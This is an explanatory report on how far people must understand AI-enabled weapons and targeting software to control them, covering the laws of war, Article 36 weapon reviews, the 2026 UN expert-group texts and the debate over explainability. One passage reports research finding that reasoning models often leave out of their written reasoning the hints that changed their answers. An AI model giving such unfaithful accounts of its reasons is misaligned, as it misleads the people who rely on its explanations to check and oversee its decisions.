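# Human understanding and control of AI-enabled weapons, and tests for national review

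## AI-enabled weapons, human control and legal review

An AI-enabled weapon system is a weapon, or the targeting system that supports it, that uses artificial intelligence to find, identify, select or engage targets. Examples range from drones that choose and strike targets by themselves to software that suggests targets to a staff officer. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2022) lists ten weapons with autonomous features and points to growth in the area they cover, the kinds of target they attack and the number of systems that operate together.

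Governments that agree on little else about these weapons agree that people must keep control of them. Russia opposes any new rules on the subject, yet its delegate called human control an important element in complying with the laws of war, according to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Control is usually thought to depend on understanding, because someone who can switch a weapon on without knowing what it will do hardly controls it. People disagree about who has to understand the weapon and what they have to understand about it. Some want the operator to know why the system picked a target. Others think it is enough for the operator to know what the system will do and where it is likely to fail. Others would spread the necessary knowledge across the chain of command, and some think nobody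 can understand certain systems well enough to use them at all.

### How the two kinds of system work

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. Israel's Harpy, an old and simple example, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself on its target. The crew launches it towards a place where they expect enemy air-defence radars. There, the drone's receiver scans for radar signals, its computer compares each signal with a stored library of hostile ones, and the drone dives at a transmitter that matches. Nobody approves the dive, and the crew makes all its decisions before launch: whether to send the weapon, where to send it, and which signals belong in the library.

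Other designs keep a radio link so that an operator can watch the weapon and call off an attack. This helps only while the link holds and the operator has time to act. In the United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully.

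A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends targets while a person decides whether to attack. US forces use one called the Maven Smart System. In outline, its image-recognition software marks possible vehicles or launchers on satellite and drone pictures, and an analyst accepts or discards each mark. An accepted mark becomes a proposed target, which other staff check and match with a weapon before a commander approves or refuses the strike. On paper, a person can step in at each of these points. The operator is whoever acts on a decision-support system's output, or whoever activates or supervises an autonomous weapon. In both cases, the commander who orders the use may be someone else.

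Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can use similar technology. The same image-recognition software can send results to an analyst's screen or steer a drone. The difference is whether the system can act before a person approves. Both also depend on much more than one algorithm. Conn (2025) lists code, sensors, outside networks and user prompts among the parts of a weapon system with autonomous functions, and warns that because the parts interact, an error in one may cause errors in another.

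In September 2026, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons, agreed to characterize them as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by the human operator. According to the UN transcript, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair distinguished between military staff picking out a particular enemy formation and naming a class of targets for the system to find. A weapon sent to find tanks is therefore autonomous, even though people chose tanks as the type of target.

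### Programmed rules and trained classifiers

The Harpy's signal library is a programmed rule. An engineer wrote down what a hostile radar signal looks like, so anyone who reads the entry can work out which signals will match it and see whether the rule is a bad one.

An image classifier's rule comes from training rather than from a programmer. Engineers collect many thousands of pictures and give each one a label, such as "tank", "truck" or "bus". The software starts with arbitrary numerical settings, called weights, and uses them to turn each picture into a score for every label. A training procedure compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the correct label gets the highest score for nearly all the training pictures. The result is a very long list of numbers, which engineers can inspect but cannot read as they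 would an entry in the Harpy's library.

An image classifier learns whatever feature separates its training pictures, even if it is not the one people intended. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), gives the example of a classifier meant to recognise fighters carrying rifles. If it has instead learned to detect people holding anything long and thin, the weapon may attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Similarly, a classifier trained on military trucks under snow may mistake a civilian truck under a white sheet for a military one. Testing will not reveal these mistakes if the test pictures include no such cases.

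The problem gets worse with inputs unlike anything in the training set. An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels and must divide its scores among them, so it still labels an unfamiliar type of vehicle as a tank, a truck or a bus, sometimes with a high score. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but that check can fail too. War produces many such inputs, including smoke, burnt-out hulls and improvised armour, and the enemy has every reason to disguise things. When the classifier is wrong, the cause may be hard to find even afterwards. 한겨레21 notes that the usual remedy is to retrain on better data and hope for better results.

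Even on familiar inputs, an accuracy figure means little unless one knows where the weapon will be used. A hypothetical classifier finds 80% of tanks and mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks. In an area with 5 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, a weapon that attacked everything labelled "tank" would hit 4 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles. In a desert with 5 tanks and no civilian vehicles, the same weapon would hit only 4 tanks, even though the classifier's score on the manufacturer's test is the same in both cases.

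### What an attacker has to know

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places duties on states and people, not on machines. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three rules that matter most here. States generally accept the core of these rules as customary law, which also binds countries that have not joined the treaty.

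Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The attacker therefore has to know what a target is and, often, what it is doing now. A tank's shape is strong evidence that it is a military objective, but a school's shape is almost no help in determining whether it houses a command post. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants autonomous weapons restricted to objects that are military by nature. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate argued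 that objects that count as military only because of their use, purpose or location are much more likely to be civilian by the time the weapon strikes.

The Protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. To comply with this rule, the attacker needs to know about the weapon as well as the target.

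Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must estimate both the harm and the advantage and weigh them against each other, but the law gives no formula for doing so. For a bomb aimed at a known building, the estimate of harm depends on the blast and on who is nearby. The task is largely the same when a decision-support system proposes a target at a known place. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon to search ten square kilometres for an hour does not know which vehicle it will hit or who will be beside it. The estimate of harm must then cover everywhere the weapon might strike and account for the classifier's error rate.

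The precautions in Article 57 of the Protocol are duties of care. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must stop an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For the user of a decision-support system, the main duty is verification, which requires evidence besides the system's recommendation, so rereading the output is not enough. For the user of an autonomous weapon, the duty to stop an attack is hard to meet. If the user has no link to the weapon through which to stop the attack, the precautions have to be built into the limits set before launch.

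The ICRC holds that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, meaning they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Israel's delegation rejected part of this. 한겨레21 reports that Israel held that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, and does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use, since surprises are common in battle. Israel is right that no article requires an accurate forecast, and Singapore made a similar point about "perfect prediction". But an expectation needs some basis, and a commander who cannot say how a weapon behaves around buses has no basis for expecting any particular effect on them. The law therefore already requires some anticipation,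 and the disagreement is over how good it has to be.

### Article 36

Those rules govern particular attacks. Article 36 of the same Protocol applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must then conduct a legal review to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The article does not prescribe a procedure or require publication, and states conduct their reviews very differently. Reviewers generally judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and do not have to imagine every possible misuse. If the weapon contains a trained classifier, they cannot judge the expected use without knowing how the classifier behaves in it.

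Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to the Protocol, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties, although the United States has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to review new weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the day the group adopted its text that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations, and that accepting the text does not amount to accepting a customary rule.

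Article 36 applies less clearly to decision-support systems. Software that only makes recommendations is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and it is debatable whether it is a "means or method of warfare". The September 2026 characterization may have widened the question, though it is unclear whether anyone intended this. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The agreed wording covers components "operating together" and depends on what they are capable of. Sari argues that, read literally, it could include sensors and analytical software merely because they may feed data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to review them under Article 36.

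### From "meaningful human control" to the 2026 texts

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013 with a paper on British policy. Later that year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed on a first mandate to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The formal expert group began meeting in 2017. From early on, "meaningful human control" included a requirement about what the person using the weapon knows. In a 2016 briefing paper, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that the word "meaningful" was meant to rule out cases where a person presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, since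 that person does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

States never reached consensus on the word "meaningful". The group's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves room for control that people exercise only before launch. Campaigners kept the older term, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) tied accountability directly to it.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, said states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations in expected use, and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, "are understood". They should do this through testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, and through guidance, training and instructions for operators and the responsible chain of command. A later passage, on accountability, called for "understandable human-machine interfaces".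 A stricter clause prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects in attack nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. Another dealt with systems that change their own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. These provisions concerned what a weapon does and what its limits are. None required anyone to know why it chose a given target or specified how much understanding would be enough.

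The June 2026 draft went further. According to 한겨레21, it required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain a system's operation to a sufficient degree. At the final session, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability had no clear meaning. A University of Nottingham representative replied with definitions, including one that described predictability as reliably anticipating a system's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey said absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for learning systems, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements.

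The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, without any of the four terms. The prohibition on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, the clause on reviewing modified systems, and the limit on the number of engagements had also been removed. 한겨레21 reports that the mission-parameters clause was removed too, but Turkey's statement that same day refers to a paragraph on mission parameters, so some version of it probably survived. A general requirement for understanding remained. Presenting the report the following week, the chair said its risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that the weapons' "use and anticipated effects" in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. That summary did not mention capabilities, limitations or interfaces, though the chair confirmed that measures on responsibility and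 accountability remained. The paragraph on legal review stayed in, and its wording seems to have become stronger, since the December draft used "should" and Turkey listed the paragraph among those with "must".

The key phrase also changed to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the new order because the old one could easily be read as a demand for continuous human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text fell short of the progress made but was sufficient to start negotiating a treaty.

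The Convention's Review Conference had to decide in November whether to do that. On 21 November, it ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and Jurist reports that states put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" on the last night, and that by half past three in the morning "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

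Supporters of a treaty mostly took this as a defeat. Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, said the delay put civilians at risk. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Løvold reads the result as giving Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules in this forum. The United States had argued for voluntary norms and Russia had argued that existing law is enough, and the decision commits neither country to more than it had argued for. Switzerland, which presided, called the decision a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unachievable.

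## The view that operators must know why the system picks a target

The UN expert group dropped explainability from its text in September 2026, but the idea still has many supporters. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) called on states to require explainability and traceability in all systems. The campaign group Article 36 favours a legal requirement of "explicability", which its page *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* says would rule out some kinds of autonomous weapon. Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher critical of explainable AI for military use, notes that the ICRC and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a key factor.

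These supporters want operators to have explanatory understanding, which means knowing why a system produced a given output. An officer with this understanding can say which features of a vehicle led the software to mark it as a missile launcher. On this view, knowing that the software is right nine times out of ten in a given kind of terrain is useful but not enough. Kovite (2019) quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who quit her job in protest at her employer's work on weapons, as saying that if someone asks why an autonomous weapon killed a person, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do".

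### The argument from reasons

The legal case for this view has four steps:

1. Whoever decides on an attack must make a reasoned judgement that this particular target is lawful.
2. A reasoned judgement requires grounds that the person can weigh.
3. An opaque system's output comes without grounds.
4. So nobody can make the required judgement from such an output alone.

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, gives the legal basis for the first step of this argument. Sullivan grants that AI may be better than people at picking out ordinary military targets, but civilians who take a direct part in the fighting are harder to identify. The US naval handbook says that international law does not define direct participation and tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available, which is difficult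 if the commander does not know the facts behind the system's output. On proportionality, Canada asks for an honest and reasonable expectation that the attack will bring an advantage, and Germany holds that nobody can calculate military advantage in the abstract. A commander who gets a proportionality assessment from a black box cannot see how it weighed civilian lives against that advantage. Taylor Woodcock thinks such systems should not assess proportionality at all. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), Woodcock found that they lack the capacity for the contextual, value-laden judgement involved.

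According to *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, a reasonable decision takes into account the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods, the remaining uncertainties, and other possible explanations. Suppose an analyst reports that a house is a command post, citing an intercepted phone call, an informant who has been right before, and motorcycles that come and go at night. The analyst adds that a clinic might attract the same traffic. The officer who has to decide can ask how old the call is, or send a drone to look for ambulances. If software instead gives the house a score of 0.91, the officer can accept or reject the score but has nothing to follow up.

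An officer has to know what went into the software's score to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Say the officer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a house is a command post, which is odds of 1 to 4. A phone call that is six times as likely if the house is a command post as if it is not raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. If the software's score is based on that same call, it adds no new evidence. An officer who does not know this may treat the score as separate evidence and give it equal weight, which raises the odds to 36 to 4, or 90%. The software's accuracy figure would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in how the officer combined the evidence.

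The argument applies only to operators who have nothing but the system's output, and operators often have more. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator watches the video, sees no weapon, and catches the error without needing to know why the system made it. This is a good answer to the argument from reasons when the target is a tank, a launcher or anything else that people can recognise in a picture.

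Checking a target by eye works much less well when there is no image to check. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that operators checked only whether the person was male. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses the case as an illustration but warns that its facts are in dispute. Israel has pointed to its wider targeting process, in which it says staff verify targets as they would without AI. But any system of this kind infers membership of an armed group from large amounts of data, and nobody can confirm membership by looking at a face. The operator therefore has to find out what the rating is based on or gather separate evidence.

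Wolf also argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a civilian might end up on the target list, including the choice of features the software uses to sort people. When training rather than a programmer determines those features, people have to find out what they are before they can check them. This supports the case for explanation, though an engineer may need the explanation more than the operator does.

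A state can reply that the law requires only feasible precautions. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military drawbacks. One drawback is delay, since an operator who spends longer on each target gets through fewer of them. Sullivan notes that Israeli officials credited another system, the Gospel, with raising the supply of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. Reading an explanation for each target might be impracticable when a rocket crew is about to fire, but it is hard to see why it would be when the target is a building that will still be there the next day.

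### Expected behaviour and intelligible reasons

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes predictability from understandability, which people often confuse. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so "for intelligible reasons".

A system can be predictable without being understandable, or the reverse. Testers might find that a classifier marks every vehicle under a white sheet as military, and could then predict that mistake without knowing what causes it. A Harpy crew can understand the weapon's targeting rule but cannot be sure at launch which radars will be transmitting when it arrives, so its choice of target may still surprise them.

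Prediction seems to matter more when people plan an attack, but reasons seem to matter more afterwards, because a record of accurate predictions does not explain why a particular attack went wrong. According to the earlier study, as summarised in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), investigators must establish why the system behaved as it did, why its use had the effects it had, and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm.

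Knowing why a system picks a target can also help people predict what it will do in cases they have not tested. If testers learn that their classifier responds to large white surfaces, they can guess how it will treat a snow-covered bus or a hospital tent. But Spazian and colleagues stress that neither predictability nor understandability is fixed or universally measurable. Both depend partly on the environment and on users' ability to understand the system, so the same weapon may be understandable to its designers but not to a conscript.

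### Where opacity may break the law

Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, examine what the law of war requires of people while they develop a weapon, before they launch it, and after it strikes. They find no rule that bans opaque AI as such, but opacity matters because it makes other legal requirements harder to meet.

The main rule during development is the ban on indiscriminate weapons. The Yugoslavia tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Developers therefore need evidence that a new weapon is reliable. Tests supply some, but nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Explanations help in the same way that a student's working helps an examiner see whether the student understood the question. Kwik and van Engers accept that no weapon has ever been 100% accurate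 and that a single malfunction does not make a weapon illegal.

The rules for particular attacks depend on what the commander can expect, and for these rules Kwik and van Engers do not require the operator to know why the system picks a target. Most commanders cannot trace an algorithm, especially with lives at stake, so asking them to interpret one at that point would probably be neither reasonable nor efficient. The commander does need a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, including how crowds or enemy countermeasures may affect it. Others should already have found the weapon's weaknesses and told the commander about them. In the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. A main contributing factor was that developers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses, so the crews had not been told of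 faults they needed to guard against.

After an attack, states must act against violations and prosecute the most serious ones, and to do either they need to find the cause. If an enemy disguise fooled the weapon, engineers need to know that before they can correct every system that runs the same software. A prosecutor also has to prove what the accused knew or intended. Kwik and van Engers draw a comparison with *US v. Coscia*, in which a court convicted a trader of manipulating a market with false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that the trader had asked for a program that would do this. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit, and it had learned the same tactic, his intent would have been far harder to prove. Intent could also be harder to prove for a commander who knows nothing about how a weapon works.

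Kwik and van Engers conclude only that one could argue that a state cannot use a fully opaque weapon and still comply with the law. They cover physical machines and leave out purely digital decision-support systems, where the argument that operators need to know the system's reasons is strongest. Few systems may count as fully opaque, since they note that opacity comes in degrees and that engineers can at least loosely rank the variables in some black boxes by importance. A state could say the same of many image classifiers. The article gives good support for explanations in the laboratory and in the investigation after a strike, but it somewhat undermines the claim that the operator must have one.

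### The argument among lawyers in 2026

Governments were losing interest in explainability before the UN talks dropped it. According to Sullivan, the US defence research agency DARPA began a programme on explainable AI in 2016, and NATO's first AI strategy named "Explainability and Traceability" as a principle. NATO's revised strategy kept the principle but set no goals for achieving it. The US-led political declaration of 2023 on military AI omitted the word "explainability" and called only for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Sullivan suspects that governments lost interest partly because of the rush to generative AI and a belief that models become harder to explain as they get better.

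William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, reopened the question in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), which lists ten questions and leaves several without a firm answer. One is whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the system reached them. The system may have been right for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce a disastrous error. Another concerns AI systems that feed information to one another, where people might be able to explain each system but not the whole.

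Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds in national policy based on what a system does and what happens if it fails. On a scale of zero to ten, a system that informs a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten, and systems for other uses of force would probably need a high score. Boothby does not say how to determine the score.

Boothby also doubts that a strict requirement would hold, because weapons with some autonomous search and identification functions already exist and a state fighting for survival will pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage. That may well be true, but a prediction about what states will do doesn't settle what the law requires of them. A stronger point is that commanders may assume that the systems their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the legal review or the instructions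 for use. This is compatible with Sullivan's view that a commander should know the basis of a recommendation. A reviewer can approve a targeting system but cannot certify that a particular house will be a command post when it is attacked. Article 57 leaves that judgement to the people who plan or decide on the attack.

### What explanations give an operator

If the law did require explanations, engineers could supply them in several ways. The most dependable is to use a model simple enough to read. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If radio traffic adds 2.0 to the total and tyre marks add 0.3, the officer can see that the radio traffic mattered more. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* describes a study of AI methods for targeting that dismissed random forests, which combine the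 results of many decision trees, because they provided no justification for their outputs. But before a simple model can be used, someone must reduce the world to a short list of inputs. This is very hard with raw images, which is why engineers turn to neural networks.

A heat map is a common way to explain how a neural network classified an image. It is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the picture that affected the result. One way to make it is to cover a small patch of the picture, run the classifier again and see how far the score falls. If the score for "tank" drops from 0.95 to 0.40 when the patch covers the turret, but barely changes when it covers the trees, the classifier was probably responding to the turret. The map shows which parts of the picture affected the score, but not what the classifier detected there. A bright patch over someone's hands could mean that the classifier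 has learned to detect rifles, or that it responds to anything long and thin.

Other software retrieves the training pictures that the network treats as most similar to the new one. If a lorry under a white sheet brings up five army trucks in the snow, the operator has a useful warning. But the network measures similarity by comparing long lists of numbers, so the operator still has to guess which shared feature produced the match. A language model can give reasons in plain words, such as "tracked vehicle with a long barrel, close to a known depot". These explanations are the easiest to read, but they may not describe the computation behind the recommendation.

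Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a classifier trained on pictures in which every tank was muddy and every other vehicle was clean might learn to respond to mud. An engineer then builds a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier's outputs, and the surrogate's rule is "tracks and a turret, therefore a tank". The rule matches the classifier on every picture in the collection and would convince any officer, but it is false, because the classifier would also label a muddy tractor a tank. Marijan (2025) points out in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that surrogates are approximations and may capture only a snapshot of what happens inside the model, and notes that some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding".

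Heat maps have failed in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, which erased what the classifiers had learned. Some popular methods still produced almost the same heat maps. Those maps looked sensible because they traced the edges of objects in the picture, but they revealed very little about the classifier.

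Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that models' written reasons are also unreliable. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A targeting assistant with the same fault might cite a vehicle's shape when a remark in an officer's message had actually changed its recommendation.

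Those models are old now, and the problem may have eased. Boothby notes that a team at Loughborough University has reported progress towards more transparent systems, but he finds it unclear how far the work has got overall. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) maintains that a system with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as one without, although it cites research from 2019 for this. Wood and Rebera, also writing in 2026, consider virtually all systems that learn from large datasets to be opaque in their core functions. For now, an officer who receives an explanation usually cannot tell whether it is faithful. Researchers still need experiments to find out whether explanations make operators more careful or only more confident.

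### Are people any less opaque?

Commanders have always relied on people and equipment whose workings they cannot inspect. Few officers could explain how a radar processes its signals. An experienced analyst may say that a convoy looks wrong without being able to explain why. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own choices. Wood and Rebera regard good military judgement as largely intuitive, a trained sensitivity that cannot be reduced to rules. If armies may act on such judgement, requiring an explanation for software's choices looks like a double standard.

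Boothby replies that people can identify, understand and learn from a human mistake, but with AI they may not discover what went wrong in time, or at all. Sullivan adds that neural networks work so differently from human thought that no amount of mathematics makes them intelligible. Most officers have some idea of how a tired or frightened analyst goes wrong, because they have been tired and frightened themselves, but they have no similar sense of how a classifier goes wrong. Radar is also a poor comparison because the engineers who build a radar understand it, and it measures an object's distance and speed but does not classify the object as a lawful target.

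These replies work better for armies as institutions than for individual minds. An analyst's account of how they reached a conclusion may be as unfaithful as a bad heat map. The analyst's report is still useful because much of it does not depend on self-knowledge. If it cites an intercepted call, a second analyst can check that the call exists, listen to it and disagree.

Software could meet that standard without being transparent. A decision-support system could attach the call, the photographs and their dates to its recommendation, and the officer could then judge the house on that evidence, even if nobody knew how the network had combined it. The officer would also see that the system had already used the call, and would avoid counting it twice. The argument from reasons therefore supports a right to evidence that the operator can check, which is much less than knowing why the system picked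 the target. The operator of an autonomous weapon cannot have even that evidence before the attack, because the weapon collects it after launch.

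## The view that operators must know what the system will do and where it fails

The operator of an autonomous weapon has to rely on what they know before launch. Some philosophers and lawyers think this can be enough if the operator has predictive understanding, which means knowing what the system will do in given conditions and where it is likely to fail. On this view, the operator does not need to know why the system behaves as it does.

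Soldiers already rely on this kind of knowledge for most of their equipment. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile may not know how its seeker works, but knows its range and the manoeuvres that defeat it. The law of war seems to require the same kind of knowledge, since its rules on attacks depend largely on the effects an attacker can expect and limit. A sergeant who has watched forty trials of a system in snow can better foresee who will get hurt there than an engineer who can describe every layer of its neural network but has never seen it tested in those conditions.

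Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that most autonomous weapons then in service used little or no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radio signals, and ships' missile defences rely mainly on an object's speed and heading. Someone who can reliably predict how such a weapon will behave where they intend to use it may know enough to use it responsibly. Weapons training teaches soldiers when a weapon works and when it doesn't, without qualifying them to repair it.

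Opaque AI makes prediction harder. Wood accepts that no training can cover every situation from every angle in every kind of weather, but thinks people ask for the wrong kind of prediction. Holland Michel's UNIDIR study gave the example of a drone sent to map a network of tunnels, and noted that nobody can say in advance exactly what it will do. Wood replies that this is also true of a soldier, and even of a simple program that always gives the same output for the same input, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. The useful question is what the drone will do if it meets, say, a dead end. Testers can find that out, but predicting what the drone will actually meet requires intelligence about the area.

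### Who explanations are for

Wood thinks explanations mainly help the people who design AI systems and the people who investigate their mistakes. During an attack by a weapon that nobody can guide or override after launch, no one is there to read an explanation. An explanation written before launch would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition in which the weapon might encounter a target. It would be either too long to use or cut so heavily that it might leave out the case that mattered.

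Explanations could be useful where an operator can still step in, but Wood sees several ways they could do harm. One example, from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is a pair of heat maps for the same photograph of a dog. One map showed the classifier's evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other its evidence that it was a transverse flute, yet the maps looked nearly the same. An operator who has seen a system do well, with a sensible-looking map each time, may start to treat the map as a justification. Fuller explanations take too long to read in combat. Even good ones might persuade an army that anyone with general training can run the system, or that a system is acceptable because it is explainable. These worries are reasonable, but Wood bases them on how people would probably behave and reports no experiments on operators.

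Wood would prefer soldiers to work with an AI system the way a handler works with a combat dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but can predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who has never met the dog. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, and doubts that a written description of them would help a stranger much.

Software is in some ways easier to get to know than a dog. Copies of the same program behave alike, so a crew can practise on a simulator with the software they will use in the field. But an update can suddenly make that experience out of date. It is also hard for anyone else to check how well an operator knows a system, unless the army has the operator predict what the system will do and counts the correct predictions.

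Wood's main example of bad teamwork is from 1988, when the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and thinks that explanations of how Aegis worked would not have helped. The US Navy's inquiry gives this some support, since the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. But a table of the system's error rates wouldn't have corrected that mistake either.

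### Limits set before launch

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon they are no longer watching. Some campaigners take meaningful human control to mean control over each attack. Wood calls this a ban in disguise, because it would rule out every weapon that acts alone, including missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. People control many things without supervising them. For example, a thermostat can keep an office at 72°F all day because somebody set it in the morning.

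Some of an autonomous weapon's limits come from its hardware, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A commander can add others by restricting where and when it operates, making it switch itself off after an hour, raising the confidence level required for a strike, or loading a list of markings it must never attack. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

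Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or large farm machinery, so Wood would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. If the weapon attacks half the bulldozers it finds, and ten are working in the area by day but only one at night, a daytime launch would hit five on average and a night launch 0.5. Launching at night would therefore cut the expected harm to a tenth without improving the weapon. But the calculation fails if the drivers have started working at night to avoid the fighting.

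Wood also suggests requiring several sensors to agree before the weapon strikes. This helps only if the sensors make different mistakes. If radar mistakes 10% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and the sound sensor independently does the same, both will be wrong about only 1%. But a bulldozer is large, loud and heavy like a tank, so all the sensors may mistake it for one, and the operator could then learn almost nothing from their agreement.

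Wood calls a machine "will-extending" when it carries out a person's decision, and "will-offloading" when the person defers to the machine instead of deciding. A commander who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, knows the weapon's faults and sets limits to match them is extending their will. An analyst who accepts whatever targets the software proposes is offloading theirs, even if every strike needs the analyst's approval. Wood regards decision-support systems as the typical case of offloading, because the recommendation comes first and influences everything the person thinks afterwards. This reverses the usual ranking, since most people assume that a system is safer if a human approves each strike.

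Wood grants that design and training can make decision-support systems better in this respect. The distinction depends on how people use a system, and they can leave decisions to an autonomous weapon too. For example, a commander who launches one with its default settings, into an area that other software picked, has decided very little.

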